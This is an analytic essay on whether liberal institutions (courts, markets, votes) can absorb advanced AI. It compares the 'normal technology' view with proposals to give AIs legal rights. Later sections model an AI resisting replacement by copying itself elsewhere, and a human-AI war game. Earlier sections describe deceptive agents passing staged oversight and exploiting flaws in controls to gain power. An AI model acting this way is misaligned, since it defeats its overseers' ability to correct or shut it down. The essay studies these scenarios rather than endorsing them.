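# Is Advanced AI Different in Kind from Past Technologies? The Argument from Liberal Coexistence

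## The question and the ways liberal societies hold unequal people together

Liberal democracy combines a market economy with government by elected, removable rulers, who are limited by law, individual rights and divided powers. The people who live under it are very unequal. Some run companies with a hundred thousand staff, while others struggle to read a tenancy agreement. They also disagree about religion, money and how to bring up children, often so deeply that discussion can't settle it. Yet most of them live together without robbing, enslaving or killing one another.

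Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) find this reassuring. If courts, markets and elections already let weak people live safely beside strong ones, perhaps the same institutions can absorb advanced AI, as they absorbed the steam engine and the computer. Other writers reply that those institutions depend on conditions that superhuman machines would remove. This disagreement is part of a wider one, which the journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reduced to whether AI is "normal". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that it is, and class it with electricity, the car and the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that changes most sectors of the economy over time. Thompson contrasts this view with that of people who expect AI systems to start building better AI systems, with unprecedented effects.

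### The argument in four steps

The reassuring line of thought can go by the name of the coexistence argument. Its steps are these:

1. People in liberal societies differ widely in ability, and their aims conflict.
2. Institutions keep the peace among them anyway, without first making them equal or bringing them to agree.
3. Advanced AI adds more differences of this sort.
4. So the same institutions, suitably adapted, can cope with advanced AI.

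Premise 1 distinguishes ability from aims. A brilliant neighbour who wants what everyone else on the street wants is no danger to them, and a hostile neighbour who can do nothing is not much of one. Institutions are useful when people have both unequal power and conflicting aims.

On aims, *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest statement of premise 2. It assumes that stable coexistence depends on conventions, norms and institutions, and does not require agreement on values. It points out that people disagree even about what fairness is: equal shares for all, more for those in need, more for those who work harder, or more for those of higher rank. Traffic law still lets strangers with different destinations and driving skills cross a city without hitting each other, and none of them has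 to approve of where the others are going. The essayist Masley gives a political example in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* Christians are a majority of Americans and can outvote everyone else, yet they cannot make their neighbours go to church. In *Alignment is social*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, the speaker says the original alignment problem is getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. In the speaker's view, human societies handle this by settling which behaviour is acceptable, without giving everyone the same preferences.

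On ability, defenders of premise 2 often point to organisations. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence is "already all around us", in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. The software engineer Kevin Lacker used the same comparison in a short version of the whole argument. As Matuschak summarises it in *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, corporations and governments are already smarter and more powerful than any individual, and people can give such powers an incentive to compete and set rules for them, such as a ban on violence. Matuschak replies that the comparison with corporations does not match what worries him about artificial superintelligence (ASI). He also sees no particular reason why a balance of power among such systems should benefit people, and he expects a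 rule like "no violence" to be very hard to implement.

Steps 1 to 3 do not strictly entail step 4. Step 4 is an inference from past cases to a new one, and its strength depends on how alike the cases are. If a bridge has carried cars for fifty years, its owner has good reason to trust it with a heavier car but much less reason to trust it with a train. This is why the words "of this sort" in premise 3 matter. Both camps can agree that AI will be very capable and still disagree about whether it differs from past cases in degree, like the heavier car, or in kind, like the train.

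The words "suitably adapted" also matter. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, like the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, think that law and trade can hold very different agents together. But in *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that liberal institutions will need updating, "Perhaps radically." They expect the basic toolkit of markets and democratic government to survive, with rights of property, contract, speech and voting filling in the details.

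### AI as a tool and AI as a party

Premise 3 can mean two things, and people who argue about it do not always say which they mean. On the tool reading, AI makes some people more capable than others, so the firm, ministry or criminal with the best systems gains an advantage. On the party reading, AI systems themselves join society as new parties with their own aims.

The difference is clearest with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and take actions, such as running code or making purchases. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that big retailers have begun to cater to agents that shop for customers, and that experts advise thinking twice before handing over a credit card.

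Suppose a customer tells such an agent to find the cheapest laptop on the market, and it buys a stolen one. On the tool reading, the agent is an instrument, and the law holds a human responsible, either the customer for giving a reckless order or the company for building the agent badly. Fining either of them does some good, because they can change what the agent does next time. On the party reading, the agent was pursuing a goal that neither of them intended, such as closing as many purchases as possible. AI researchers call such a system misaligned. The customer who pays the fine may stop using the agent, but the fine gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

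Goldstein and Salib make the same distinction. They see an AI system fully aligned to one person as an extension of something markets already handle. A single trader with algorithmic help can direct millions of share transactions a day, and if the algorithm misbehaves, the courts can punish the trader. They think AI systems with private goals will require bigger legal changes, including rights and duties for the systems themselves and some way of telling agents apart, so that a court can identify which one broke a contract. Some writers consider such systems likely enough to plan for. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* advises that if people cannot avoid creating non-human entities with diverse intelligences and goals, they should not count on being able to judge those goals precisely.

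Someone can accept the coexistence argument on either the tool reading or the party reading and reject it on the other. For example, a person who trusts AI systems to obey may still worry a great deal about whom they will obey. Some systems don't fit neatly under either reading, such as an agent that does what its owner wants only nine times out of ten.

How capable the AI is also matters. Superhuman AI here means AI that outperforms the best people, and organised groups, at most tasks that confer power, such as making money, writing software, planning a military campaign or winning over voters. The definition includes groups because a well-run company already outperforms any single person. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, since winning at chess confers very little power.

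The AI systems of late 2026 come close to that standard in some fields and fall well short in others. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of skill does not reach far beyond mathematics and code, so a model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Results on paid work are uneven. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in November that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without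 human help and pass 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that agents completed about one in four real work tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), published in July, before the current models came out.

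### Six mechanisms and what each one needs

We can distinguish six mechanisms of coexistence, or ways liberal societies stop unequal people from preying on one another. Each works only under a certain condition. It helps to consider them separately because the general claim that institutions keep the peace is too vague to test.

| Mechanism | How it keeps the peace | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
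| Deterrence | Breaking the rules costs more than it brings in | Offenders whom someone can find and hurt |
| Exchange | Each side gets more by trading than by taking | Each side has something to sell |
| Votes | Rulers must satisfy the public to stay in office | Voters whom officials can count, and rulers who depend on them |
| Dispersed force | Whoever tries to seize power runs into others who can stop it | No one able to beat all the rest |
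| Correction of errors | People notice bad rulers and bad policies and replace them | Errors that show, and that someone can undo in time |
| Conscience | People keep the rules when nobody is watching | Members who mostly want to keep the rules |

Take deterrence on a city bus. A ticket costs 3 euros, the fine for riding without one is 100, and inspectors check one journey in twenty. A fare dodger saves 3 euros a trip and pays out 100 ÷ 20 = 5 on average, so even a passenger with no scruples does better to buy the ticket. In general a penalty deters a person who cares only about average gain and loss when

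p × F > g

where p is the chance that somebody catches the offender, F is how much the penalty hurts, and g is what the offence brings in. A passenger who can vanish at the next stop brings p down to nothing. One who has no money and does not mind prison does the same to F. In either case the left side falls to zero, and raising the other number does not help.

Exchange protects people even when others are more skilled at everything they do. A surgeon who types twice as fast as her secretary may still want the secretary. If the surgeon earns 600 euros an hour in the operating theatre, an hour of typing costs her 600 euros in lost surgery, while the secretary does the same work in two hours for a total of 60 euros. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. Two parties gain from trade when their relative costs differ, even if one of them is better at everything. The secretary can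 be the slower typist as long as she offers something the surgeon would rather buy from her than do without or get elsewhere.

Goldstein and Salib base their account of votes on selectorate theory, a model in political science in which rulers want above all to keep their jobs. A ruler's winning coalition is the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a town of 10,000 voters, for example, a mayor might have a million euros to spend. If she needs the support of 5,001 voters, she can give each of them just under 200 euros, and most would probably prefer a decent road. If she needs only the fifty biggest landowners, she can give each of them 20,000 euros and neglect the roads. The larger the coalition, the more reason she has to provide things that everyone can use. This reasoning assumes that it is clear what counts as one voter. Goldstein and Salib point out that if each AI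 system had a vote, and anyone could produce more of them, whoever bought the most computing power would get the most votes.

Force in a liberal society is dispersed. A mayor who loses an election and refuses to leave needs police officers to guard the town hall, clerks to go on issuing permits and a bank to honour her cheques, and any of them can refuse. Masley describes the present balance as "delicate" and says it depends on most people adding economic value and having many ways to withdraw from important systems if someone threatens their political power. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* concerns the opposite case, in which whoever controls an artificial superintelligence can defeat any opposition, including the army, and democracy continues only if that person allows it. Goldstein and Salib say that no such dominant power has ever existed. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume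 both took up the older question of whether peace also requires individuals to be roughly equal in strength.

Elections also let voters correct mistakes, even if the voters aren't wise. Suppose a council makes the high street one-way and the shops are half empty by Christmas. In May the voters replace the councillors, and the new ones change the street back. The voters don't need to understand traffic engineering. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, note that voters need only be able to tell that things are going badly. The losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. But the example depends on a mistake that is visible within months and easy to reverse. If the council had demolished the high street, the voters could still have removed the councillors, but that would not have brought the street back.

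Conscience is easiest to see where the other five are absent, such as at an unattended farm stall with a box of eggs and a tin for the money. No one is watching and the sums are too small to involve the police, yet the farmer puts eggs out again the next day because most people pay. An essay in Fortune (2024) described modern life as a larger version of this, a world "where we depend constantly on other people doing what they should", from bringing home berries to keeping the water drinkable. It is debatable how much of this comes from conscience. Leibo and colleagues list several other reasons people comply with rules they dislike: they accept the procedure that produced the rule, fear the state, profit from the system, or are used to it. On their account, a society can function even if many members only behave as if they agreed. Still, police and courts can deal with the few people who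 break the rules only as long as most others follow them unprompted.

The six mechanisms also depend on each other. Deterrence depends on dispersed force, because a fine means little to someone strong enough to ignore the court, and an honest election needs vote counters who would not cheat even if they could. Sometimes one mechanism makes up for the lack of another. A bedridden pensioner has little to sell and could not fight off a burglar, but he has a vote, the burglar has reason to fear prison, and most of his neighbours would not want to rob him. So showing that AI would remove one of the six conditions does not by itself defeat the coexistence argument. A critic has to show that the remaining mechanisms would not be enough.

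## The view that AI is another general-purpose technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people should keep under control, and they think people can do so without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. In the coexistence argument's terms, they adopt the tool reading and try to explain how institutions would adapt.

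Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that they expect AI to have social effects nobody can foresee. They claim that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they call this claim very weak, close to a tautology. But the view is hard to refute because it is partly advice. If a bank gave an AI agent unrestricted access to its accounts and lost everything, they could reply that the bank should not have given the agent that access.

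### From the laboratory to the factory floor

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into stages. Invention yields new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into use, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. In Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

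These stages run at different speeds. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because each round put people on the roads at risk. Hospitals also have reason to adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already noticed.

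Organisations change slowly even where nobody's life is at stake. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which other researchers dispute. If they are right, the slow pace would help error correction most. For example, a city that has fifteen years between its first driverless taxi and its ten-thousandth can get the rules wrong several times and still fix them.

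They also think this holds however fast the laboratories make progress, because many of the limits on AI's power are outside the AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at ICML in July 2026, Narayanan was more conditional, saying the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that build better AI systems. He doubted that even this would transform the economy quickly, since a new medicine would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. The example works well for cures but not for harms, because someone who wants to release a poison doesn't need to run a trial.

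### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Writers who worry about superintelligence often focus instead on intelligence, ranking minds on a single scale with mice near the bottom and a future machine far above Einstein. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview with Narayanan, takes its title from this distinction. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more such tool. They predict that it will not meaningfully outdo trained people who use simple software at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

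They draw the feared sequence as a chain with two arrows:

capability → power → loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with people who expect superintelligence that AI capabilities will keep rising. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to make powerful systems safe through alignment, which means training them to want what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment too brittle to rely on, so they focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power. Liberal societies already do much the same with people. A bank counts its tills and doesn't let even its most capable cashier approve her own loan, so it doesn't have to rely on every cashier being honest.

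Suppose a firm has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. Under the security rule of least privilege, the agent can draw on only one account and pay only suppliers on a list. An auditor tests it on old invoices before the firm switches it on, and again every few months. Monitoring software alerts a manager when a payment looks odd. A circuit breaker stops all payments once the day's total passes a limit, and a fail-safe stops the agent from paying anyone if it malfunctions. The manager doesn't approve each payment. Narayanan and Kapoor reject requiring such approval because the manager would either approve payments without really checking them or lose out to a competitor who skips the check. In their guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

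Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to the worry about misaligned agents is that organisations hand over responsibility in steps, so a robot that shoplifts when sent for paperclips will never get to run a factory. This is a good answer for machines that take orders too literally but a poor one for deception, because a system that behaves well until it is given control would pass every step. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem. In their view, developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception, and the safeguards outside the model remain in place. The payment limit still binds a deceptive agent, provided the agent can't find a flaw in the software that enforces it. An agent good enough at finding such flaws could use its capability to gain power that no one had granted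 it.

### Steamboats, meat and driverless cars

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions can restrain dangerous competition. They point to industries where firms once cut safety to compete: American steamboats in the nineteenth century, meatpacking and mining around 1900, and aviation in its early decades. They argue that this competition began because firms could leave others to bear the consequences of accidents.

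A steamboat makes the logic clear. Suppose a better boiler costs the owner 1,000 dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 3% to 1%, and that an explosion does 100,000 dollars of harm. On average the boiler prevents 2,000 dollars of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But if only a fifth of the harm falls on the owner, he saves 400 dollars and does without it. In general he buys the boiler only if

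s × d × H > c

where s is his share of the harm, d is the drop in the chance of an accident, H is the harm and c is the cost of the precaution. A more scrupulous owner has to charge higher fares, and passengers who can't judge a boiler from the quay will take the cheaper boat.

Regulation can break this pattern in several ways. Inspectors can require the better boiler, courts can raise s by making the owner compensate the victims, and certificates can show passengers which boats are safe. But a court can't collect more compensation than the owner has. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a reckless AI company's bankruptcy is little consolation if the company "might take down civilization with it". They want to prevent such concentrations of power.

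Narayanan and Kapoor cite driverless cars as a recent case in which they believe safety helped cause commercial success. Waymo deployed cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, after which General Motors gave up on the business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how it would fare. Four companies are a small sample, but Cruise's case at least shows that a regulator can punish carelessness by revoking a licence.

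Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went worse than transport. It is usually clear which car hit a pedestrian, but researchers still argue about whether social media feeds contribute to teenagers' depression. Regulators have also had a century to develop standards for transport, and in the early decades of the car few people thought safety was the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Their cases support the fairly specific claim that institutions cope when harm is visible, someone can trace it to a firm, and society can survive the accidents that happen before adequate rules are in place.

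"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments have little reason to race each other toward careless use of civilian AI, since the accidents would happen at home. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which provoked a backlash in many countries. The essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it leaves a large gap in the coexistence argument. Whether force stays dispersed depends on who commands the strongest weapons, and the history of steamboat inspection offers little guidance on that.

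### Resilience as policy

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They would put most defences near the potential victim. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't reveal whether they are a marketer or a fraudster, but the company receiving the email can filter it, its browsers can block the fake website, and its staff can learn to be suspicious. These measures help whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or a misaligned system.

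They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which would limit who can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models (those anyone can download and run). They think governments can't enforce such limits for long, because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also fear that nonproliferation would leave a few companies in control and create single points of failure.

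Thompson accepted much of their economic argument but thought the dangers of AI might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They acknowledge that slow diffusion does not protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce first. They argue that the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They recall the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Software makers responded by paying people to report flaws, fixing flaws faster and adopting automatic testing tools, and governments did not ration computers. The testing tools, which anyone could download, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match.

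The history of restrictions they give is more mixed. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But after terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted more federal surveillance. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that extraordinary measures need a strong justification, especially when they are precautionary, burden people who did not cause the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking.

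They admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and Congress finds it hard to coordinate the many bodies that would have to act. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation in November, still called resilience the most neglected defence. It describes existing institutions as a source of stability that needs "serious reforms". So "suitably adapted", in step 4 of the coexistence argument, refers to a great deal of work that nobody has yet done.

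Resilience also requires a choice about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they spread power and help defenders, but acknowledge that such models would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

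In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that the great upheaval people expect from AI began two centuries ago, with industrialisation. Since then, people have lived among systems that process far more information than any individual could.

Farrell and Shalizi build on Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and the study of organisations. Simon held that people have limited minds and face a complicated world, so they build institutions that simplify it. In a market, when a drought ruins a harvest on another continent, flour costs more and a baker uses less of it without hearing of the drought. A ministry reduces millions of lives to categories on a form. Farrell and Shalizi call such a simplified picture a coarse-graining. Each one discards information, and somebody usually benefits from the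 omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade it unseen. The owners of the grain elevators then blended good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how.

On this account, a language model is another coarse-graining, made from a very large body of text. Someone who asks it about a tenancy dispute is drawing, through a machine, on what many people have written about such disputes. Farrell and Shalizi, with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, call it a "category error" to see large models as developing into self-motivated agents.

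Weyl and Lacker, by contrast, compare AI to corporations, which they treat as superhuman agents that people have learned to live with. Farrell and Shalizi deny that markets and bureaucracies have intentions, though people often talk as if they did. In the coexistence argument, AI would then be closer to a new institution, comparable to the price system or the civil service, than to a powerful new neighbour. Farrell and Shalizi do not find this especially comforting, since markets and bureaucracies have destroyed older ways of life and often look monstrous to the people they harm.

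They also reject the idea that AI will replace bureaucracy. An agency in the 1930s had to choose between spending to revive the economy and spending to help the unemployed immediately. No calculation determines how much of one goal to give up for the other, so officials at every level bargain and adjust. Statistical models also do worst on rare cases, which are often how experienced officials learn that a rule needs changing.

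This shows that AI would make a poor substitute for a good civil service, but a ruler who wants obedience may not mind. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and wrote in 2025 that managers would say "jump" and millions of agents would ask "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi doubt that control will be so complete, because models are opaque and factions will manipulate them. But the comparison leaves out the clerks who can refuse an order. An agency that replaces them with software loses that check, even if the software is bad at the job.

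### Agents that work for hours unsupervised

An obvious objection to both accounts is that AI agents can already work for hours without human help, which makes them look more like employees than like tools or libraries.

Narayanan replies that such agents have become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. Suppose an agent gets 70% of tasks right. It might always succeed at seven kinds of task out of ten, in which case a firm can give it only those seven. Or it might fail at random on 30% of its attempts at any task, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. Standard tests do not distinguish these two cases. Narayanan's team measured consistency, robustness to small changes, awareness of failure and the severity of mistakes in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that time, while reliability rose by only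 five or ten percentage points. He concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and being fit for high-stakes work.

Reliability matters more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error will complete a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Kapoor and colleagues add that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their tests, though those tests predate the newest models. The researchers expect AI to do best where success is easy to verify, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that pattern. The proof fits less well with Narayanan's remark in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of scientific creativity, although a human mathematician shared the work on it.

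The reliability argument is about current AI, and Narayanan hopes that reliability will improve. When it does, one of the essay's own arguments will weaken. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. But if an agent rarely errs, paying a person to supervise it mostly adds expense.

At that point Narayanan relies on politics. He says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and that societies should refuse to allow it. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) similarly argues that total automation is only one direction AI could take. This narrows the conclusion to the claim that liberal institutions can cope with AI if they also stop it from becoming a party in its own right.

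Farrell and Shalizi could answer that something can act for a long time without a will, as a tax office does when it pursues revenue for decades. They also cite research suggesting that models become a "hot mess" as they reason for longer, which would make their failures look more like industrial accidents than plots. Critics can accept all of this and reply that a system without a will can still do damage. Farrell and Shalizi decline to plan for the possibility that the institutions they study become irrelevant "when the bots come marching in", which they call a pious or blasphemous hope.

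## The view that law and trade can hold very different agents together

Narayanan wants societies to bar AI systems from owning companies or hiring and firing people. Other writers expect some systems to become parties in their own right anyway, with goals nobody chose for them and abilities well beyond any person's. They still think people can live safely beside such systems, provided everyone trades under the same law.

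Hanson made this case in a 2009 essay, "Prefer Law to Values". He had asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid, easy to kill and without values of their own. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots would need the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

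Hanson compares choosing robots to choosing a new country when you have to leave your own. A migrant would look for friends, work, cheap goods and little crime, and she wouldn't much care how the locals answered a survey about their values. If she were retiring, she could ignore the job market too, but she would still need the locals to respect her savings. Hanson expects people to be like the working migrant until robots become vastly more capable than people, and like the retiree after that. People would then have few skills to sell, but their savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich economy.

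A retiree who moves abroad is safe partly because the locals rely on the same courts. If a judge let a builder keep her deposit without doing the work, the builder's other customers would start to worry about theirs. Hanson thinks the law could protect people in the same way if robots used it among themselves as well as with people. But the retiree can look up a country's crime figures before she moves, and no such figures exist for a society of superhuman robots. Critics add that human courts work largely because most people have a conscience, which robots may lack.

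### Bargaining with a paperclip maker

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving misaligned AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. Many safety researchers instead want to keep such systems under tight control.

Barnett denies that conflicting goals are enough to cause a fight, since people have conflicting goals all the time and mostly live in peace. He cites a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational states go to war when war destroys things both sides want. Both sides would usually prefer some settlement. Fearon concluded that rational states fail to reach one mainly because they hide how strong they are or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

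Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give a simple example. Humans and AIs are competing for a stock of resources. A war would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. In general, a side that has a chance w of winning a war that destroys a share d of the resources can expect

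w × (1 − d)

The two sides' expected shares from war always add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra share d for them to divide, however unequal they are. But the terms of the deal depend on their relative strength. If the AIs had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from war and humans 4%. Both sides would then prefer peace even if humans kept only 5%.

Barnett accepts that AIs might extort people, but he doubts that this would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would also create a great deal of wealth. People could end up richer even with a small share, since 5% of an economy a hundred times the size of today's is five times today's entire economy. But Fearon's reasoning gives people no assurance that their share would stay at 5%.

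Barnett's best-known example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Theft and violence would be poor strategies for it, because it can't make paperclips if the authorities imprison it or switch it off. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy paperclips instead. Suppose it can earn enough for a million paperclips a year over the next twenty years, and a fraud would bring in three million more, with a 40% chance that the police catch it and switch it off. The expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8 million paperclips is larger than the gain, so it does better to stay honest. If the law forbids it to own anything, it has no earnings to lose and the same threat hardly deters it.

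Barnett grants that law could not restrain an AI that valued stealing for its own sake, but he thinks such goals are rare. He also expects AIs to have less reason to harm people as people become weaker. Modern states, for example, could easily wipe out the remaining hunter-gatherers but have little reason to, because hunter-gatherers are no obstacle to them. One objection is that people destroy the habitats of wild animals even though the animals are no obstacle. Barnett answers that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and make contracts, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. AIs might also want a norm that protects the weak, since each of them may one day face a more capable successor.

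### Why both sides attack by default

Salib and Goldstein turn this kind of reasoning into a formal game. They focus on AIs of moderate power, which might win or lose a fight with humanity. The owner of a weaker system can just switch it off, and a much stronger system would risk nothing by attacking.

Under present law, an AI system is its maker's property. A company whose model shares 40% of its goals has good reason to replace that model if it can get one that shares 80%. The old model can't pursue its own goals once it is gone, so it has reason to resist, perhaps by copying itself to a computer elsewhere. The police, and in a serious case the army, would then side with the company. The AI therefore has reason to fear everyone who might enforce the company's rights, which could mean all of humanity.

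In the game, humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other side. Humans attack by shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, and AIs attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, because the survivors could hit back, so a side that attacks tries to disable the other for good. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

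| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

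Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on assumptions. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first gives an advantage, and they treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. They acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their prediction of war is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

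Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off. A simple ban on deleting them usually doesn't help either. It could work if, for example, AIs got 1,500 for working obediently and humans got 3,500 from that work. AIs would then rather obey than fight, which would get them 1,000, and humans would rather use the AIs than leave them alone, which would get humans 3,000. But this works only if AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no such ban could solve it.

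AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans could gain by breaking it. Humans who expected AIs to become stronger every year might prefer to attack while they could still win. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes between protecting AIs as passive recipients of care and giving them legal autonomy.

### How contracts change the game

An ordinary sale between strangers is a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, buyer and seller get 1 each if they don't trade and 3 each if both keep their word. If only one does, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing, so without courts neither side risks trading. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation, each gets 2 instead, so each side does better by keeping its word, whatever the other does.

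Humans and AIs can't solve their larger problem with a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. But they can make small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, then offer another trade the next month. To trade this way, it would need rights that companies already have. It would need the right to own property, or somebody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, or people could extract good terms by threatening to destroy it.

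Each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the relationship. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Trade also gives the AI something to lose, so courts can fine it for small offences and bar it from some markets for larger ones.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value future gains less than present ones, and write that including it would in general just require more deals. That understates the problem. If each deal counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth

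3 ÷ (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.99, that comes to 300, so no number of deals could outweigh a 5,000 prize. Trade is worth more than attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein could fairly reply that the numbers are only illustrative and that people and AIs might sign billions of contracts, which would make patience less important. But peace would then depend on how large the gains from trade are compared with the gains from attacking, and nobody knows that ratio.

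The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter how long it has been trading, as if war wiped out its savings. If the attacker could keep its savings, only the prospect of future trade would hold it back, so a long history of peaceful trade would not protect people once the AIs expected to gain nothing more from them.

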